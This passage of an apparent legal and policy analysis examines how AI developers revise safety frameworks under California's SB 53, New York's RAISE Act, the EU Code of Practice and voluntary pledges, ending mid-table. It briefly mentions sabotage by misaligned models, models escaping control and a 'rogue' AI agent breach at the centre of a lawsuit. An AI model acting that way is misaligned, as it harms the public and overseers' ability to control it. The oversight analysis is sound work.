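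It is also unclear when a developer "makes" a modification. It could be when the leadership approves the new text, when the text takes effect, or when staff first act on it. On the last reading, the developer in the example would have until 10 April to publish. If the developer missed its deadline and published on 15 April, it would have broken the publication rule, but SB 53 does not specify whether the old version would apply again in the meantime.

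A more practical problem is proving when a rule changed. A developer that broke its old rule on 11 March could later claim that it had changed the rule on 1 March. SB 53 does not require the developer to notify anyone on the day it makes a change, or to keep version numbers, a changelog or an archive of old versions. The Attorney General would have to look for dated minutes, drafts or messages showing whether the change came first.

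Because the example involves a public release, outsiders would probably notice a discrepancy before day 30. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, summarising how far outside evaluators were involved and what it did to fulfil its framework. A careful reader on 11 March could see that the report did not match the framework on the website. If the developer wrote that it had followed its framework and didn't mention the change, the state could also argue that the statement was misleading, and the developer would probably rely on the good-faith exception.

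If the developer had begun using the model on 11 March but only inside the company, it would not have had to publish a report, but it would have had to summarize its assessment of the risks from internal use for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office keeps those summaries confidential. The gap between changing a rule and publishing the change therefore matters most for models that the public cannot yet use. A developer can close the gap voluntarily by publishing each new version on or before its effective date, as Anthropic promises to do for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

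### Weakening a duty lawfully

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own duty by revising its framework. If the developer in the example had published the new version on 1 March, with an honest justification, the state would have had little basis for objecting to the release ten days later. One of ARI's main criticisms is that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". ARI adds that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from announcing that it will do essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

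The new version must still address all ten topics, although an unambitious answer to each would be enough. A later revision also cannot excuse an earlier breach. If the developer had released the model on 25 February, when only the old version existed, the 1 March revision would not have excused the breach.

The justification requirement is a weak limit on changes to a framework, because SB 53 does not require a good reason. A developer could probably satisfy it by writing that outside testing was delaying its releases. The justification does have to be truthful, however. If the developer claimed that its safety team had recommended the change when the team had opposed it, the state could treat the justification as a misleading statement about how the company manages risk.

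Requiring a developer to follow its own framework also gives it a reason to make vaguer commitments. A developer that promises "two outside teams, with at least four weeks of access" risks a penalty if it falls short on either number, and it could avoid most of that risk by promising only "appropriate external input." The specific promise is more useful to the public, but such a law could discourage developers from making it unless the law also sets a minimum level of detail.

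SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction where it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to comply presumably covers the redacted passages too, since the law defines a framework as the developer's documented protocols. If so, a developer could make a material change to a redacted passage, and the public would see only the redaction and a general explanation.

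### Separate compliance frameworks

SB 53 applies to a company's "frontier AI framework", which may not be the document containing its best-known safety commitments. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would use this framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

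| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements | Anthropic's own view of good practice |
| Weapons risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | No threshold |
| Risks from the AI itself | Sabotage and loss of control | Sabotage by misaligned models |
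| Automated AI research | Not among the risks Anthropic lists in its announcement | A main threshold |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |

The differences can decide whether a promise is enforceable. If a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own that caused $2 billion in damage, that risk would fall within SB 53. Anthropic addresses cyber offence in its compliance framework but not in the thresholds of its voluntary policy. A model that doubled the pace of AI research would cross a threshold in the voluntary policy, but SB 53 would cover it only if it posed one of the dangers the statute names, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

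In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company dropped the central promise of its voluntary policy in version 3.0. It did so openly, but SB 53 may not have been the reason. If the law covers only the compliance framework, rewriting the voluntary policy was not a material modification, and Anthropic had no legal duty to publish or explain the change.

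The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts as a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and much of the policy fits that description. Anthropic also concedes in version 3.4 that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". But the law requires each developer to publish "a" framework, and Anthropic has clearly said which document is its framework. A court would probably accept that choice, as long as the document covered everything the law requires.

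The voluntary policy still has some legal significance because the rule on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If Anthropic falsely wrote in a Risk Report that it was logging all its critical AI development, the state could act on that statement even though the report belongs to the voluntary policy.

Employees also need to know which framework the law requires the company to follow. California law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute, and Kodama and Chen give a breach of the company's published safety policy as an example under SB 53. That example is straightforward if the company has only one framework. If the company also has a voluntary framework, an employee who reports a breach of it may not be reporting a breach of the law, and might need to rely on a narrower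 protection for staff who assess or manage these risks and report a specific and substantial danger.

OpenAI has also had a separate legal document, its Frontier Governance Framework, since May 2026. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that February was about safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone making the same complaint about a June release would first have to check whether the Frontier Governance Framework also required those safeguards.

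A developer could instead put everything in one document and label the parts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that marks which passages come from the European code, which from SB 53 and which are additional good practice. One document is easier to follow, and it prevents a company from advertising stricter commitments than the ones that bind it. But the company's lawyers may remove ambitious goals if failing to meet them could lead to a penalty. Separate documents let the company keep those goals, but readers then have to track two revision histories.

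When Anthropic's compliance framework first appeared, the company's online portal displayed it as images of pages that readers could not easily copy. This made it much harder to compare versions of the framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally stricter. ARI praised the bill in November 2025 because it would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with legislators, who then had to pass them separately. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

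The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one based closely on SB 53. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York now shares California's definition of a large developer, its duty to comply with a published framework and its 30-day rule for material modifications. A developer that changes its framework on 1 March 2027 and acts on the change ten days later would therefore raise the same question in both states.

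The remaining differences mostly make New York's law a little stricter. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. This could reduce the incentive to be vague, because a framework that mentioned only "appropriate external input" might fail to meet New York's requirement from the start. If a developer uses one detailed framework for both states, the extra detail also becomes enforceable in California. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

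New York has set up more ways to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the registration. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the law on 17 November.

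The amended act also has a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to settle the 30-day question by regulation. California gave no agency the power to define a material modification or decide when one takes effect. A rule that no change applies until the developer publishes it would remove most of the doubt. New York would have to include an exception for emergencies, since a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its safeguards should be able to tighten them the same day.

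### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter requires a framework much like those SB 53 covers. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means, and the Commission may ask it for more information than it asks of signatories.

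The Code is much more precise about versions than either state law. Signatories must include with every framework update a version number, the date, and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. These duties apply even to changes that the signatory considers immaterial.

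In the example, the developer would have had to send its new version to the AI Office by Monday 8 March, three days before the release. European officials would have seen the text 23 days before the Californian deadline for publishing it. They would not necessarily learn of a change only after a model was on the market, although a developer that changed its framework the day before a release would still comply with the rules.

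Signatories must assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they will fail to follow it. The assessment must record any time they did not follow the framework, and why, much as Anthropic did voluntarily in 2024. With dated versions, an official can check each case against the text that applied at the time.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
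|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Required content | The developer's approach to ten topics | How the developer handles the same ten topics, in detail | A state-of-the-art framework, with some fixed minimums |
| Changes that trigger notice | Material modifications | Material modifications | Every update |
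| Who receives notice, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Record of the change | A justification | A justification | A changelog with reasons, a version number and a date |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing the AI Act |

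The Code also limits how far a company can weaken its framework. Signatories commit to keeping it "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so they cannot defend a weaker version just by showing that their competitors are no better. They must also have independent outside evaluators test each new model, with limited exceptions, such as for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one. The developer in the example might therefore break the Code on 11 March even if its new framework had taken effect properly.

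Anthropic and OpenAI were free to narrow their voluntary documents, but as signatories they could not narrow the Code in the same way. Anthropic narrowed its insider rule in May 2025, as described earlier, but according to Kodama and Chen, the Code requires a signatory's security goal to cover insider threats. OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category a month earlier, but signatories must still assess harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with it. This gives companies another reason to keep a separate legal framework and outsiders another reason to read it.

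The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU regulators may therefore have a complete, dated series of versions while the public has none. SB 53, by contrast, gives the public the current text but does not require anyone to keep old versions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

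A company can be fined for infringing the Act, but departing from the voluntary Code is not in itself an infringement. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so an investigation is likely to start with a breach of the company's framework. The signatory could respond that it met its legal duties in another way. That defense would not work under SB 53, because failing to comply with the framework is itself the violation.

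### Enforcement by December 2026

No regulator has yet settled which version binds. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty for breaching a framework, and New York's law is not yet in force. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has come closest by investigating OpenAI.

In August 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain dated drafts and messages that outsiders lack, so they could establish which text a company was using on a particular day.

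California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The central allegation is that this lack of safeguards led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

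A public nuisance claim concerns harm or danger to the community, so OpenAI cannot defeat it by showing that it followed its own framework. The state can bring such a claim alongside one under SB 53, which leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. But to prove that OpenAI breached a framework, the state would have to show which document, and which version of it, OpenAI was bound to follow at the time. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework only after the breach, so the new text could not excuse what had already happened.

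### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in January 2027.

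The most relevant proposal for frameworks is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would pre-empt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with support from both parties. Anthropic replied that its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

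The effect of federal preemption on SB 53 would depend heavily on the federal law's wording. A law that displaced state disclosure rules would probably remove the duties to publish a framework and to justify material modifications. It might leave the duty to comply with the framework, because that duty is not strictly a disclosure rule and SB 53's remaining provisions can survive if a court strikes down others. California could then enforce a framework that the developer no longer had to publish and could change without telling anyone.

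A federal law would also need its own transitional rule. Suppose Congress pre-empted SB 53 from 1 July 2027, while the Attorney General was still investigating the release of 11 March. Unless Congress said how to treat earlier violations, the developer could argue that the state had lost its power to punish them, and the state would reply that the old law still governed what the developer did in March.

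## Promises to governments and the general law of changed promises

AI developers have also made joint safety pledges to governments. The three most important are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. All three are voluntary. Anyone who wants to hold a company to one of them, or to an old framework that no AI statute covers, has to use the general law on consumer protection, contracts and investment.

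### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers examine major new models, to protect unreleased model weights and to publish a report on each significant release. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to *More companies agree to Biden's voluntary commitment plan for managing AI risks*. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

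Nine of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments had also signed the 2023 ones. The 2026 accord has fewer signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

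| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force | No end date | No end date reported |
| Amendment | No procedure | Companies' approaches "may evolve", with reasons given publicly | Regular meetings to update standards |
| Relation to other pledges | Companies may add commitments of their own | Repeats all eight 2023 commitments in short form | No replacement of earlier pledges reported |
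| Effect of new law | Ends the commitments | Not addressed | Companies committed "regardless" of whether law requires the controls |

The 2023 commitments exist in two versions. The July text, which OpenAI reproduces in *Moving AI governance forward*, applies to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to models more powerful than the best one the company itself has made. Suppose a company releases its most powerful model yet, which beats GPT-4 but not the newest rival models. The September text covers the release, but the July text covers it only if "current" means the frontier of July 2023. Like an undated reference in a standard, "current" could instead mean the latest frontier, which could change every few months.

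The September text is also softer in places. Companies promise to pay attention to biological, cyber and other dangers in their tests "where relevant" to the model, a qualification the July list lacks. Nothing in the September text replaces the July text for the first seven signatories, so the natural reading is that each company is held to the version it signed.

Of the three sets of commitments, only Seoul's has an express clause on changing course. Under paragraph IV, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories commit "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic dropped much the same promise from its own policy in version 3.0, in February 2026, without withdrawing from Seoul, so a critic could argue that the Seoul promise still binds it. But the companies also wrote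 that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if they explain why in public, and that range includes paragraph IV. Anthropic explained its change in public, so on that reading it followed the Seoul procedure. The same reading would let any signatory drop the strongest promise in the document by publishing an explanation.

The critic can reasonably answer that the clause lets companies change how they meet three outcomes, the first of which is that they "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company that proceeds with a risk it admits it cannot contain may have changed the outcome as well as the approach. The text supports both readings, and the signatories named no one to choose between them.

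### When the 2023 commitments end

The companies wrote in 2023 that they "intend" their commitments to last until regulations arrive, which is weaker than promising to keep them in place until then. They also did not say whose regulations would count. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* noted at the time that the EU and China were already producing rules, while American legislators were not close to passing a national law. If any country's rules were enough, the commitments could have lapsed without the United States regulating anything.

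The preface to the July document makes that unlikely. In a passage preserved in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies were probably filling a gap until such legislation passed.

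State law has since filled part of that gap. California's SB 53 overlaps with the 2023 commitments on testing, security and public reporting, but doesn't cover labelling AI-generated images or researching bias. If the eight commitments can only lapse together, partial regulation leaves all of them in place. They might then never end, because one is a promise to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, and no regulator is likely to require that. It makes more sense to let each commitment lapse when a law covers its subject. A company subject to SB 53 could then argue that the statute had replaced its promise to report on new models, but it would still be bound by its promise on labelling.

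A change of president is not among the listed events that end the commitments. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but he could not revoke the commitments, because they were the companies' own promises. The White House page is now an archive "frozen in time", and no official seems to have released the companies from their promises. Anthropic reaffirmed the pledges in March 2025, after removing them from its website. That August, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies against the 2023 text. On average, the companies had publicly shown that they met about half of the criteria, and only 17% of those on securing model weights.

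The change of government did remove the official most likely to complain. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* had criticised the 2023 text as vague about accountability and enforcement, and a promise that vague depends heavily on whether the government that obtained it still cares about it.

The later pledges don't appear to have ended the earlier ones either. A new agreement normally replaces an old one if the parties say so or if keeping both is impossible. Companies can keep all three pledges. The Seoul signatories affirmed the 2023 list instead of replacing it, and the 2026 accord, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), concerns internal controls and audits. A company that publishes no report on a major new model could satisfy the 2026 accord and still break its 2023 promise.

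*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, and that the French group CeSIA objected that it was too weak. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten more principles in December. If each new pledge stated whether it adds to the earlier ones or replaces them, readers would not have to infer it.

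### What the general law asks of a claimant

President Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao, in *Biden administration secures commitment*, had similarly concluded that probably nobody could enforce the 2023 commitments directly, because they were neither a statute nor a regulation. A claimant would need to use one of several indirect routes in American law.

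| Route | Who can sue | What they must show | Which text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deception: a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices. Unfairness: substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no greater benefit outweighs | Usually what consumers were told when they bought or handed over data |
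| Breach of contract | A party, or someone the parties meant to benefit | A promise given in exchange for something, a breach and a loss | The text in the contract, with any valid amendments |
| Promissory estoppel | The person who relied on the promise | A clear promise, reliance that was reasonable and foreseeable, and injustice unless a court steps in | The text the person relied on |
| Rule 10b-5, on securities fraud | Buyers and sellers of securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A materially false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly; private claimants must also show reliance and a resulting loss | The statement as it stood when made |
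| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | A material falsehood or omission in the registration statement; no proof of intent | The registration statement on the day it took effect |

No court appears to have applied any of these to a developer that revised a safety framework. The argument below therefore relies on cases about other kinds of promise.

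### Gateway Learning and quiet changes to published terms

The FTC's experience with changed promises comes mostly from privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, collected parents' names and addresses and their children's ages and genders, and promised not to sell or rent this information. FindLaw's *Website Privacy Policies* recounts that the company then rented it out, and in June 2003 rewrote the policy to permit sharing and applied the new text to families who had signed up under the old one.

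The FTC (2004) charged Gateway with misrepresentation for breaking its original promise, and separately with unfairness for how it changed its privacy policy. The unfairness charge is more useful here because it meant that publishing a new policy did not free Gateway from the old one for information it already held. In a settlement, Gateway agreed not to apply material changes retroactively without consumers' consent and gave up the $4,600 it had earned, according to the FTC. The agency called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy.

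In effect, the FTC supplied the transitional rule the company had left out. Information stays under the version in force when the customer provided it, and the new version covers only information provided later. An equivalent rule for safety frameworks would keep a model under the version in force when its training began.

The FTC returned to the subject in February 2024, when its *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned that a company may break the law if it loosens its data practices and tells consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024)). However, this was a blog post about data, and a post does not bind a later commission. Gateway is also limited as a precedent because a settlement is not a court's ruling, though Solove and Hartzog argued in *The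 FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that companies' lawyers treat such settlements much like precedents.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) suggests that a company that breaks the White House commitments could face FTC action because it made them publicly. That is plausible if the company has made a false claim. For example, if a developer advertised outside testing to its customers after quietly stopping it, the FTC could argue that the developer was deceiving them.

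An openly announced revision is much harder to challenge. Suppose a hospital bought a year's access to the invented developer's models in February, partly because version 1.0 promised outside testing for biological-weapons risks. Version 1.1 ends that promise in May. The hospital is no longer getting what it was promised, but to prove unfairness the FTC would have to show a substantial injury to consumers. The testing mainly protected people who might be attacked with such a weapon, most of whom have never bought anything from the developer. Gateway's customers had given the company information it could misuse, and the hospital has no close equivalent.

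The FTC may also be reluctant to bring such a case. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. States have their own consumer protection laws, and California's pending suit against OpenAI may produce a ruling on deceptive safety claims before any FTC case does.

### Contracts that one side can rewrite

Published frameworks and the joint pledges are not usually contracts, because nobody gives the developers anything in exchange for them. A customer's contract could incorporate a framework, but commercial contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement, which would normally exclude the framework.

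Even in a contract, a promise can be unenforceable if its maker kept complete freedom to change it. Lawyers call such a promise illusory, because someone who says "I will do this unless I decide otherwise" has not committed to anything. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster could change its terms at any time and nothing stopped it from applying the changes to earlier disputes. The rule hurt Blockbuster, which had written the terms, but in a lawsuit over a safety framework it would help the developer, which could argue that its unlimited power to amend the framework meant it had never made an enforceable promise.

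Courts often avoid that result by reading limits into the power to amend. The case closest to safety frameworks is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (California Supreme Court, 2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other jobs if their jobs were eliminated, and that it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1992 it ended the policy without showing that such a change had occurred, and former managers sued.

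The managers lost by four votes to three. The majority held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned. This employer could therefore end its policy even though the condition in the policy had not been met.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its central promise in February 2026 was similar, because the company did not rely on the exception in its policy. An employee would find it difficult to show that the promise had become part of an employment contract, and even then, *Asmus* suggests that Anthropic was free to end it. But the company announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the employee could argue that it gave no notice. The White House commitments also run for an indefinite period, "until regulations come into force", so a signatory could probably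 leave on reasonable notice even if a court treated the pledge as a contract.

Unannounced edits are less likely to be enforceable. In *Douglas v. District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to check for changes. A developer whose contract does incorporate its framework therefore could not safely rely on an edit it never mentioned to the customer.

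### Relying on a promise that was not a contract

Promissory estoppel helps people who acted on a promise that was never part of a bargain. The obvious claimant is the engineer who joined the invented developer in February because of its promise of outside testing. She would have to prove that the promise was clear, that the developer should have expected people to act on it, and that she did so, perhaps by turning down a better-paid job. A court could then award what she lost. It would be unlikely to order the developer to bring in the testers, so even a successful claim would not make the model safer.

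The main difficulty for someone who relied on a developer's promise is showing that her reliance was reasonable. Frameworks generally contain terms on updating, so the developer would argue that she knew the promise could change. She might answer, as Anthropic's critics did over version 3.0, that she had expected corrections but not the removal of the promise itself. Her case would be stronger if the promise concerned one model already in training rather than a general policy.

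A claim can also fail because of how the statement was worded. General Motors won tax relief from the Michigan township of Ypsilanti for its Willow Run car plant after one of its managers told officials that the investment would let the plant keep people employed if demand was favourable. When the company decided to move production to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. The state's court of appeals reversed the order in 1993, finding that the company had expressed hopes and expectations, as businesses seeking tax relief usually do, but had not promised to remain. By that standard, Anthropic's statement that it "expect[s]" to lead the industry could not support a claim, while its commitment to publish Risk Reports every three to six months is at least worded as a promise. The governments that obtained the joint pledges would face the same problem with the word "intend".

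### Statements to investors

Under securities law, a company can be liable for misdescribing its safety practices to people buying its shares. A description that was accurate when investors relied on it does not become fraudulent because the company later changes its policy. If a company tells investors in January that it uses outside testers and stops using them in May, the January statement was true when made, but the company could be liable if it repeats the statement in June.

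General statements of principle usually do not create legal liability. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code, arguing that the code had misled them. The same appeals court that decided *Douglas* rejected the claim in 2017, because a code of conduct is a statement of aspirations and not a claim that everyone obeys it. Developers would make the same argument about much of a safety framework, but it would not protect a factual statement, such as a claim that outsiders had tested a particular model.

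Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made these rules relevant. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company's leaked prospectus had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Duball quotes a further warning about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger. But a warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened, so a company has good reason to update the text before the sale.

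On 10 November, Anthropic replaced its statement about the automated research threshold. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it reads on the day it takes effect, so a buyer in the offering would have to base a claim on the final wording, not the October draft. The law is also stricter for a first public offering than for later statements, because the statutory protection for forecasts does not apply. A determination based partly on expected progress could still count as an opinion, though. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, investors can challenge an opinion if the company did not hold it or left out facts whose omission made it misleading.

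Rule 10b-5 also covers companies that have not listed their shares, because it applies to private sales. OpenAI delayed its public offering but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to Basu. An investor who bought because of a false account of OpenAI's safeguards could sue under the rule.

Investors can recover only for financial losses, however, and a weaker safety policy may not cause any. If a developer drops an expensive commitment and its shares rise, its shareholders have no loss to claim for, even if many other people are now exposed to the risk. Those people can sue if they are actually harmed, and the first private case over the Hugging Face breach was a suit of this kind. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion, so they can win without showing what OpenAI had promised or in which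 version.

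## Whether revision weakens accountability

Almost any single revision has an explanation that sounds reasonable, so it helps to compare many revisions by many companies when judging whether revision in general weakens accountability. Several researchers have tried to make this comparison since late 2025.

### The July 2026 safety index

American public radio covered one of these comparisons, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). On 7 July 2026, NPR Illinois carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

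The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, but only four indicators concern safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

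The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger threshold. The companies' own documents support this, but the reviewers gave expert opinions and did not count or code individual changes. The summary attributes the view that the retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers", while the detailed findings attribute it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The word "quietly" is WBUR's. The index doesn't separate announced changes from unannounced ones, and Anthropic had explained its largest retreat at length.

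The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights.

The grades are a poor guide to how firm a company's promises are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C+. Two months later Anthropic withdrew its central promise, yet in July 2026 its framework earned a B-. Reviewers liked its detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review. Meta's framework also rose, from D+ to C-, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C and OpenAI's stayed at C+. A framework can evidently become more thorough while becoming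 less firm, and a single grade combines both qualities.

### Counting the changes between versions

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They found some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and warned that without changelogs outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. But their scores, like those in the 2025 study of the White House commitments, mainly cover a single point in time.

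*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) separates announced from unannounced changes. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. For twelve revisions by seven companies, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new one. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered who must act, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how strong its wording is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result.

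For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of each change and its direction. Of 392 material changes, the explanations fully identified 140 (36%), mentioned 134 vaguely (34%), and omitted 118 (30%). The share of "silent" changes is therefore 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure, or 64% if it does not.

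| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
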